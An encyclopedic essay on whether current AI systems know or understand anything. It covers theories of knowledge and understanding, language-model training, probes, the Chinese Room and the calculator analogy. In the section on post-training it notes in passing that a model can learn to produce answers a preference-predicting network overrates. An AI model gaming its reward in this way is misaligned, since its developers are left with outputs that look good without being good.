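# Whether current AI systems know or understand anything

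## Knowledge, understanding and how AI systems learn

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether current AI systems know or understand anything. The debate is mostly about language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next.

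Language models can often work out what a text leaves unsaid. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, and a model can infer that the speaker may not rate the colleague highly. Specialists disagree about whether a model that draws this inference understands the sentence. A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether a model that learns only from text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. *The debate over understanding in AI’s large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that 51% of the 480 respondents thought so and 49% did not.

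Some of this disagreement is about the systems, but much of it is about the words "know" and "understand", which have several meanings even when people use them about each other.

### Knowledge

Philosophers usually start with knowledge of facts, such as knowing that Vienna is the capital of Austria. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional analysis: a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The truth condition rules out confident mistakes, and the justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

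Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some hold that justification depends on the believer's evidence. Others, called process reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce far more true beliefs than false ones. The reliabilist standard is easier to apply to a machine, since anyone can count right and wrong answers.

The three conditions are also not quite enough for knowledge. Suppose Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, facades that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn in the county and thinks "there is a barn". His belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, yet most philosophers would say that he does not know, because he was lucky. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and no repaired definition has won wide acceptance since. "True, justified belief" is therefore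 a working definition that fails in some odd cases.

The belief condition causes more trouble for AI systems than the odd cases do. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* (2026) that it is controversial whether current systems have beliefs at all. One possible response is to deny that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a quiz on English history but gets most answers right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Opponents reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he does not know. People could make much the same replies about a language model that gives the right date.

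People know how to do things as well as knowing facts. An instructor may point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way you could swim", and the pupil may believe this and still be unable to swim. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how is a distinct kind of knowledge, and for a long time most philosophers agreed. More recent "intellectualists" hold that it is knowledge of facts in a special practical form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. If Ryle was right, a system that reliably writes working programs might know how to program even if it has no beliefs about programming.

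### Understanding

Knowledge can be easy to acquire and limited to isolated facts. A person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding is usually harder to acquire, and is commonly described as grasping how the parts of something are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen before and anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. Understanding comes in degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer of these connections.

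One test of understanding comes from the philosopher James Woodward (1997), who wrote that a good explanation lets one answer "what if things had been different" questions. Passing this test takes more than correct calculation, as a flagpole and its shadow show. Given the angle of the sun, one can compute the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length, but only the first calculation explains anything. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but, as Woodward points out in *Explanation*, moving the light to lengthen the shadow does nothing to the pole. Someone could do both calculations correctly without understanding that the shadow's length depends on the pole's height and not the reverse.

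### What would make a machine's success understanding?

Chen and colleagues offer a framework for applying these ideas to machines. They sort the definitions of understanding that people already use, often without saying so, into two main families, without defending any single definition.

On a model-based account, understanding something means having the right internal representation of how it works. On an ability-based account, it means performing well across a range of tasks concerning it. Two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time illustrate the difference. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets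 76%.

The table below works through the example at two different times. The observed fall of 19.3 metres is an invented figure, slightly less than the ideal one because air slows a falling object.

| Program | 2 seconds (in the table) | 2.5 seconds (not in the table) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP | 19.3 m, the recorded fall | no answer | 83% |
| EQUATION | 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 m | 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25 ≈ 30.6 m | 76% |

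EQUATION loses marks because its formula leaves out air resistance. LOOK-UP's entries come from real falls and so include it, which is why LOOK-UP does better wherever it has an entry.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept both scores and still disagree. Dr Benchmark holds that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, because performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode holds that EQUATION has it, because its formula captures how distance depends on time, while the table only lists cases. Dr Decode treats a test score as indirect evidence about what goes on inside a system. Further marking of the same test could not settle their disagreement.

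An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, though. Its defenders can require success on cases outside the table, and then the question about 2.5 seconds favours EQUATION. Questions of Woodward's kind also favour EQUATION. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the formula gives a fall of 3.2 metres in 2 seconds, but LOOK-UP's table contains nothing corresponding to gravity that could be changed. The formula also has no term for mass, which correctly implies that in a vacuum a heavier ball falls no faster. The two accounts again give different verdicts if the table is so large that it has an entry for every question anyone will ask, as in Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies.

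EQUATION's formula is not exactly true of objects that fall through air, and it is very inaccurate for a feather. Whether that counts against its understanding depends on whether understanding requires accurate representations, which philosophers dispute. Some argue that it does not, because scientists learn a great deal from frictionless planes and other things that do not exist. Others reply that such idealizations help only because of what they represent accurately.

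Each family of accounts has a characteristic weakness. A model-based account must specify which internal properties matter and deal with representations that fail to guide behavior. Chen and colleagues mention a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. An ability-based account must justify inferring a general ability from a finite set of answers. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Scores can also mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer report that the early language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but dropped to chance once researchers removed giveaway cues such as the word "not". BERT had relied on a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right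 answers in common cases without following the general rule.

Some definitions of understanding combine the two approaches. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires a system to have an internal model that captures some of the regularities of the subject, and to make adequate predictions systematically from that model. A representation that plays no part in prediction, such as a law someone never uses, would not count, and neither would correct predictions that don't come from the model. The definition is deliberately thin and is not meant as an analysis of the everyday word.

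People who find both families too generous can add requirements, such as one about etiology, the history through which a system got its representations or abilities. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions, and that sessions with a very similar person, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state. One might say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met. If so, history matters, because nothing else distinguishes the two cases.

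Philosophers have the same argument about people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagined a reader with dyslexia whose misreadings happen to turn an inaccurate history book into a string of truths. Kvanvig held that the reader could come to understand the history. Others find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world by sheer luck. Requiring understanding to have the right causal origin does not obviously favor EQUATION over LOOK-UP, either. If the entries in LOOK-UP come from real measurements, its connection with falling objects is very direct, although anything it understood would be narrow.

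The other requirement is phenomenology, or conscious experience. It is most plausible for subjects such as love or grief, because a person who has never felt them seems to miss something. It is less plausible for subjects such as how a bicycle works. People often feel that they understand how pedals push a bicycle forward and turn out to be wrong, so the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. Researchers also have no widely accepted way to measure experience, so the requirement is currently hard to use as a test for machines.

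### How developers train a language model

A language model gets whatever facts and rules of grammar it has from a long series of small corrections, rather than from people writing them in by hand.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains how a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each number into a longer list of numbers that can represent several possible meanings at once, then adjusts the list based on the other tokens. The list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

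During training, the text already contains the right answer. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Austria is Vienna", and after "is" the network gives "Vienna" (treated here as a single token) a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty would be about 0.1, and at 1 it would be zero. The program then computes how the penalty would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this over a very large body of text, in a stage developers call pretraining.

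*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the outcome of training as an approximation to the probabilities of language in context, and the weights as a lossy compression of the training text. Neither is literally a table like LOOK-UP's. Models reproduce some passages word for word, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. A given answer could still come from something more like LOOK-UP or something more like EQUATION, and which one it is may well vary by subject within the same model.

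Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so developers train it further to make it helpful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later training, describes the usual methods. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to example instructions. They also have people choose the better of two answers from the model, then train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. A second network that predicts human preferences often judges the answers instead, but the model can learn to produce answers that this network overrates. Mathematics and programming allow a stricter method, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct or its code passes tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely.

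All of these methods change the same weights that hold whatever the model learned in pretraining. For this reason, Lin objects to calling a finished model "just" a next-token predictor. The description fits the output, which the model still produces one token at a time, but it leaves out that developers have also rewarded some models for getting the right result, not only for predicting the most likely continuation of internet text.

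### Reasoning, tools and the meaning of "the system"

In ordinary use, conversations do not change the model's weights. The model takes the user's text and computes probabilities for the next token. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A product that seems to remember its user normally stores notes outside the model and inserts them into later prompts.

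Two additions to this loop make a large difference. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each token of that working becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a database. The surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

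Current models write software, analyse documents and solve hard mathematical problems. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and newer models are stronger. Anthropic, an AI company, says Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026, can "understand" text and images and handle conversation, analysis, coding and creative work.

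With tools and users in the picture, a question about whether "the system" understands something has no single subject. Chen and colleagues separate four possibilities:

- a kind of system, such as language models in general;
- one trained model with its weights fixed;
- a trained model together with tools, the internet or a person's instructions;
- a model and its user, taken as a unit.

The same ambiguity exists for people. One can ask whether a school's graduates understand logic, whether they understand it when they have pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands something that none of its members understands alone.

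Lin describes medical trials that show how far the answers can diverge. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same cases, physician and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The physicians scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. On an ability-based account, then, a model may understand diagnosis better than a doctor and that model together, depending on how the two work together.

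### Probes and interventions

Performance tests are enough for someone who holds an ability-based account. A model-based account requires evidence from inside the network, and here AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists. A brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a researcher with access to the network can read the exact activity of every unit.

One method is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and recorded the activity in its intermediate layers. They trained a classifier to identify from this activity alone whether a statement was true. After some further processing, it correctly classified 94% of the statements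 in a test set.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can pick out, but not that the network uses it. The information might have no effect on what the network does, like Newton's law in the brain of the person who misapplies it. Or the probe might have detected something that only correlates with truth in the statements tested.

Researchers test whether a piece of internal activity matters with an intervention, in which they change the activity and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Keller and Eisenmann report a case in which researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' tracing of the model's internal activity indicated two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation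 like this is called a circuit. If the tracing is right, replacing the activity that stands for Texas with the activity that stands for California should change the answer to Sacramento. If the model still answered Austin, the supposed Texas step would either be something else or be unnecessary for producing the answer.

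## The argument that AI is a tool like a calculator

A pocket calculator gives the right answer to almost any sum, yet few people think it knows arithmetic. Many philosophers and scientists see AI systems the same way. They accept that these systems often give good answers, but hold that any knowledge involved belongs to the people who build and use them.

### How a calculator adds

A simple electronic adder works in binary, which writes numbers using only the digits 0 and 1. The columns stand for ones, twos, fours and so on from right to left, so 3 is 11 (one two plus one one) and 4 is 100. In each column, a small circuit takes three inputs: one digit from each number and a carry from the column to the right. It produces a digit for the answer and a carry for the column to the left, according to fixed rules:

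| How many of the three inputs are 1 | Digit in the answer | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 and 1, the adder starts with 11 and 01. In the ones column both digits are 1 and there is no carry, so the circuit gives 0 and carries 1. In the twos column the digits are 1 and 0 and the carry is 1, so it again gives 0 and carries 1. In the fours column only the carry is 1, so it gives 1. The answer is 100, or 4.

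The wires hold only high and low voltages. Engineers arranged the connections so that the voltages would follow the table, and they could do this because they understood arithmetic. They can also prove that the table gives the right sum for numbers of any length, as long as the adder has enough columns.

Robert Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, points out that numbers are not physical things, so no machine can literally take them in and give them out. An adding machine can only turn button presses into displays. It adds because people can interpret the buttons and displays as numbers so that the display always stands for the sum. Cummins imagines archaeologists who dig up an adding machine and know from documents what it is, but cannot read its symbols. When they turn the handle, the results look random until they find the interpretation that makes them sums.

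On Cummins's view, a calculator represents numbers simply because its workings match addition. He distinguishes this kind of representation from intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about dogs. One can therefore accept that a calculator represents numbers and still deny that it has any thoughts about them.

### Searle's adding machine and the Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) wrote that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and that a programmed computer understands no more. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he thought an adding machine had no grasp of arithmetic, not even a poor one.

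People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle regarded such remarks as metaphors, and thought they come naturally because tools extend the purposes of the people who use them. He argued that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything.

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. His main example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would say no, although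 the story does not include this detail. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what normally happens in restaurants.

To show that such a program does not understand the story, Searle imagined running one himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can recognize the symbols only by their shapes.
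3. They give him a third batch, with further rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back.
4. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and the symbols he sends back answers.
5. Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle so skilled at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

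Searle held that he would still not understand a word of Chinese. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so the computer would not understand Chinese by running it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false.

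Searle's argument allows for machines that think. He regarded brains as machines, and thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too. He considered it an empirical question whether something made of quite different materials could have those powers. But he denied that running a program could ever be enough for understanding. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

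Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm assumes part of what he needed to prove. A simulated rainstorm contains no water, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a simulated chess player makes real moves. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like rain or like arithmetic in this respect.

### The systems reply

Many critics accept that Searle would not understand Chinese, but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system could understand Chinese even though he does not. He plays the role of the processor in an ordinary computer, and hardly anyone claims that a processor by itself understands stories.

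Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and symbols, leave the room, and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He argued that if he does not understand Chinese and everything in the system is in him, the system does not understand it either.

Critics object to the last step. In an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Jack Copeland argues that part of a person can do something the person cannot. Parts of the brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. Likewise, part of Searle might understand Chinese even though Searle does not. Ned Block and David Cole compare the case to multiple personality, with two minds in one head.

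Cole supports this with questions that Schank's programs were never asked. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle's height, home or breakfast, and would not depend on his opinions or memories. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle, so asking Searle whether he understands them does not test whether anyone does. John Haugeland similarly says that Searle only implements the other mind. Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, giving a different life story in each language and denying in each that it knew the other.

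Searle had considered the idea of a Chinese subsystem in his head and found it absurd. His English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also thought the systems reply would imply that far too many things have minds. His stomach processes information too, at some level of description, so if a suitable program is enough for understanding, it is hard to see why stomachs and livers don't understand things. Roger Penrose, who defends Searle's conclusion, imagines the population of India carrying out the program together and finds it very implausible that this would produce some disembodied understanding.

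The stomach example is a fair challenge to anyone who counts every process as a program. It is less of a threat to an ability-based account, which judges understanding by performance, because stomachs do not answer questions about restaurants. Penrose's example relies on the intuition that a crowd cannot understand anything that its members do not. The same intuition would count against brains, since no single neuron understands English. Someone who had only studied neurons individually might find it just as implausible that they understand English together.

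Searle complained that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. Anyone who offers the reply as proof does assume this, but most critics need only the weaker claim that the man's lack of understanding proves nothing about the system, and that claim seems right. The room example does not affect the other part of Searle's case, which is that a program does not give symbols meaning merely by moving them around according to their shapes.

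Searle raised the same objection to programs that imitate the brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system would copy the order in which neurons fire, but Searle thought it would lack the brain's power to produce understanding. He did not explain what gives the brain this power, so it is difficult to check whether water pipes or computer chips lack it.

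### Maps, abacuses and judgment

Other versions of the argument rest more on what tools are than on what programs are. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The map is not ignorant of the way either. People make and use maps and abacuses for their own purposes, and these tools have no purposes of their own. Goddu and colleagues place language models in the same category, in reply to Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that such models may have some knowledge of the world.

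Goddu and colleagues base their argument on agency. They hold that a language model has no tasks of its own and only performs its users' tasks, or more strictly that it does nothing at all. Developers designed ChatGPT to seem like someone who writes and answers questions, so it is unsurprising that it does. Its answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who read them. They argue separately that prediction alone cannot yield knowledge of causes, but the point about tools does not depend on that claim.

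Being useful for someone else's purposes is not enough to rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs to serve human needs, and a guide dog may well know the way home. One reply is that a dog, as a living and social animal, also has needs of its own, while a language model has none. That may be the right place to draw the line, but the argument would then depend on whether AI has needs, not on whether it is a tool. It would also have to show why only something with goals or needs of its own can know anything. The traditional conditions for knowledge (truth, belief and justification) do not include needs, though one could argue that belief requires them.

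In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whose work Goddu and colleagues cite, distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation and other skilled handling of representations, and computers are extremely good at it. Judgment is careful thought by someone who is committed to the truth about the world and takes responsibility for acting well in the situation at hand. Smith thinks current AI systems reckon but do not judge.

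When four friends split a restaurant bill of 100, a calculator divides 100 by 4 and gives 25, as it would whatever the 100 stood for. A person with judgment may notice that the bill includes a dish nobody ordered, or that one friend only drank water and is short of money. The calculator cannot be wrong about these things, because its answer does not depend on them.

A language model is a less clear case, since it can point out the extra dish if a user shows it the bill. Smith could answer that this is still reckoning, though much more sophisticated, unless it matters to the system whether the bill is right. That answer would make the distinction between reckoning and judgment hard to test. If no performance could count as judgment, the claim that AI systems lack judgment rests on a view about what they are, and even a system that catches every mistake would count as reckoning, as a calculator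 does.

### Does a calculator think?

The comparison between AI systems and calculators assumes that calculators themselves have no mental abilities. Larry Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, questions this assumption with a short argument about a calculator that he calls Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Both premises sound obvious, because doing sums in one's head is a standard example of thinking and nearly everyone says that calculators calculate. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

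Many of Searle's allies deny that a calculator does arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, even a computer's calculation is "as-if" calculation on the weak AI view. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, likewise holds that computers do not do arithmetic. They move electrical impulses around, and people give those impulses numerical meanings. The person using a calculator does the adding, much as the person using a hammer drives in the nail.

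Hauser considers four things that real calculation might require and Cal might lack. He asks critics to apply each requirement to people as well as machines. He rejects any requirement that implies that people do not think, or that nobody can tell whether they do.

One objection is that real calculation may require consciousness, meaning that it has to feel like something to whoever does it. Hauser replies that nobody can directly check whether anyone else has such feelings. If consciousness were the test, people would have to doubt whether their friends think, and they do not. Searle had already answered a similar point by writing that the question is what people attribute to others when they say that others think, not how they know that others think. Hauser's reply shows that consciousness is hard to use as a test, but it could still be essential to thinking. People also have better grounds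 for attributing consciousness to one another than to calculators, because people's bodies and brains are similar to one another's.

Critics often object that computers lack autonomy because they only do what people tell them to do. Hauser replies that if the evidence for free will is a feeling of freedom, there is again the problem of knowing what other people feel. If that feeling is not evidence, he argues, people cannot be sure that they themselves are free. Critics would have to show that some human acts are free in a way that no computer's acts could be, and he sees no way to do that.

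**Intentionality.** Searle held that a computer's symbols mean something only to its users. Hauser thinks this is the consciousness objection again, unless critics can name an observable difference between symbols that mean something to a system and symbols that do not. Dretske had already named one in a 1985 paper. A person's word "dog" means dogs, he argued, because seeing or hearing actual dogs can prompt it. A computer may store a line of code stating that dogs are animals, but no dog has ever affected it.

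Hauser doubts that the connection has to be so direct. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, wrote books full of words for things seen and heard, and it would be absurd to say that most of those words meant nothing to her. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody can see or hear a number. Even if "2" means two only for someone who can apply it to pairs of things, a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, and Hauser suggests that Cal could count key presses or the repetitions of a step in its program.

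Hauser questions whether calculation counts as thinking only when it belongs to a mind with many connected abilities. He imagines a laptop, Sparky, that runs the same addition procedure as the calculator Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not, just because Sparky can do other things as well. Dretske himself remarked that nobody denies that a person can love just because they cannot do differential calculus. Hauser asks which other abilities calculation requires, and why.

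Hauser first presented the argument in 1991, and the computer scientist William Rapaport responded at the same meeting. The exchange appears in Hauser and Rapaport (2005), *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*. Rapaport agrees that Cal calculates, but distinguishes two senses of "thinking". A thing thinks in the weak sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the strong sense only if it has all or most of them, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation. Cal thinks in the weak sense, which Rapaport finds unsurprising, just as he accepts that thermostats have beliefs in a very weak sense. Calculating is not thinking in the strong sense, so the first premise is false.

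Rapaport also corrects one of Hauser's examples, pointing out that an ordinary calculator cannot count its own key presses. The calculator does connect the numerals on its buttons and display with the internal states that stand for numbers, and Rapaport accepts this as a modest kind of intentionality. But it lacks a theory of arithmetic. It does not know what adding is, and it cannot set itself problems or interpret its own answers.

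Hauser replies that a difference in amount is not a difference in meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. He has many more mental abilities than his cat, which cannot do arithmetic, yet he thinks both have a mind in the same sense. A strong sense of "thinking" that requires human conversation would exclude the cat as well as the calculator. Hauser also argues that the weak conclusion is not trivial, because Searle and Dretske reject even that.

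Rapaport worries about where the weak sense of "think" would stop applying. His examples are a calculator that can add only 2 and 3, a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and a sheet of paper with the whole sum written on it. He is tempted to draw the line between devices that carry out a procedure and objects that only record one. If he is right, calculators and running language models might think in the weak sense but maps and books of tables do not, so a map and a calculator are poor examples of the same thing.

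Hauser's argument succeeds against people who think it obvious that calculators have no mental abilities. It does much less to show that calculators understand arithmetic, since his calculator, Cal, can add 2 and 9 without any grasp of why 9 plus 2 gives the same answer. Language models display, at least outwardly, the abilities that Rapaport finds missing in calculators. They can explain carrying, make up problems and look for mistakes in a pupil's work. Someone who thinks that calculators don't understand because they lack these abilities cannot give the same reason for denying that language models understand.

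### Plus and quus

So far, both sides have mostly taken it for granted that there is a fact about which operation a calculator performs. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem for this assumption in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out with an invented operation called quaddition, or "quus", written ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
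- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has never added any number as large as 57, so all of their past answers fit quus as well as plus. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. A sceptic claims that they always meant quus by "plus" and should have answered 5. The claim is wild, but Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it false. The past sums do not, because they were only "a finite number of examples", as Kripke writes in a passage quoted in Ted Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

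If someone replies that the person learned a procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, Kripke's sceptic can ask the same question about the procedure, as DeLancey explains in *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*. Perhaps "carry" meant carrying only in sums with small numbers. Another reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125. A disposition determines what someone will say, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and the sceptic wants to know what makes 125 the right answer.

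The same problem applies to machines, which are finite and can break. If a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner will say that it has malfunctioned. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, stresses Kripke's reply that this assumes the machine was supposed to add. If its program was for quaddition, 5 is correct and 125 would be the malfunction. Feser concludes that no physical feature of a computer can settle whether it is doing addition or quaddition.

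Ordinary adders provide a less fanciful example. Suppose an adder that can show only two binary digits adds 11 and 01 as before. It loses the final carry and shows 00. An engineer would say that the device adds and that 3 + 1 is too large for it. One could also say that it perfectly performs an operation other than addition, in which the numbers go round from 3 to 0 as the hours on a clock go round from 12 to 1. Both descriptions fit every answer the device can give, including those nobody has tested.

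Cummins's account helps with part of the problem by ruling out the most contrived interpretations, since it requires the machine to do the work rather than the interpretation. Nobody can read an adding machine as a multiplying machine just by interpreting its display differently. It shows "4" for both 2 + 2 and 1 + 3, so the reader would have to take the first "4" as four and the second as three, which would mean working out the products separately and ignoring the display. But Cummins accepts that a device matches many operations, and admits that he has no exact definition of a permissible interpretation. Both readings of the two-digit adder seem reasonable.

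For practical purposes, the designer's intentions settle which function the device computes. The manual describes it as an adder, so the missing carry is a limitation. Kripke's sceptic would then ask what the designer meant by "add", which raises the same problem about a person. The quus argument therefore does not show that people add and machines do not. If the problem has no solution, nobody means anything definite by "plus", and if it has one, the solution may also apply to some machines.

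Even if some fact makes a device an adder, a finite list of correct sums does not prove that the next one will be right. This is rarely a worry with a calculator, because an engineer can inspect the circuit and compare it with the design.

### Designed machines and trained ones

People still often compare language models to calculators. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, describes language models as extremely sophisticated "calculators" for words and argues that they are not truly intelligent. The software developer Simon Willison has used the phrase "calculator for words" as practical advice. The paper *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* concludes that the phrase usefully discourages people from treating a language model as a search engine, but gives them little idea of how to use one well.

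Willison mentions a flaw in the comparison that Andy Baio pointed out to him. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same question, but a language model may not. This difference is fairly superficial because it arises largely from the surrounding software, which picks each token partly at random, using the probabilities that the network computes. If developers make the software always pick the most probable token, the answers vary much less.

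A more important difference is that engineers design a calculator's rules, while a language model acquires its rules in training. Developers choose the network's general structure, the training text and the training method, but they do not choose what each weight will contribute to an answer. Nobody proves that the learned rules are correct before the model goes into use.

Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* that this difference defeats the Chinese Room argument. Searle's rulebook only converts strings of symbols into other strings, but a language model, Wright argues, builds a kind of map of meanings during training. In his example, each animal has two numbers, one for how deadly it is and one for how fast. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model uses thousands of numbers for each word, and few of them have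 such simple labels, but words with similar meanings tend to end up close together. Wright concludes that these systems have semantics (meaning) as well as syntax (rules for arranging symbols).

Such an internal map is good evidence of understanding on a model-based account. It is less effective against Searle's argument, which he meant to cover every possible program. Given enough time and paper, a person in the room could do a language model's arithmetic by hand and would still learn no Chinese. To Searle, the coordinates of the tiger would just be more symbols. Schank's programs also had internal representations, as Searle acknowledged. People wrote those, whereas a language model acquires its own through training, but the Chinese Room argument does not depend on where the rules come from.

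Training makes it harder to claim that all the knowledge belongs to the toolmaker. The people who design an adder understand addition, and their understanding explains why it works. The developers of a language model may speak no Chinese and still produce a model that answers well in Chinese, so their knowledge of the language cannot explain its success. Defenders of the comparison can instead credit the people who wrote the training text. This is convincing when a model repeats a fact that many people have written down, such as the capital of Austria, but less so when it solves a problem that none of those people had solved. Goddu and colleagues could still say that only the readers know the solution is correct, but the model's success would then depend much less than a calculator's on what its makers and users already knew.

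Because of the same difference, the usual reason for trusting a calculator does not apply to a trained network. When a calculator shows a wrong sum, its owner can compare it with the design and call the result a malfunction. A trained network has no such design for arithmetic. Suppose a network has learned from many small sums and gets them all right, but gets larger ones wrong. Every part of it may be working as training left it, because it may have learned a rule that agrees with addition only on sums like those it has seen, as quus does for numbers below 57. Nobody specified the rule, so the developers have to test the network on new sums or examine its internals to find out what it is.

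## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning
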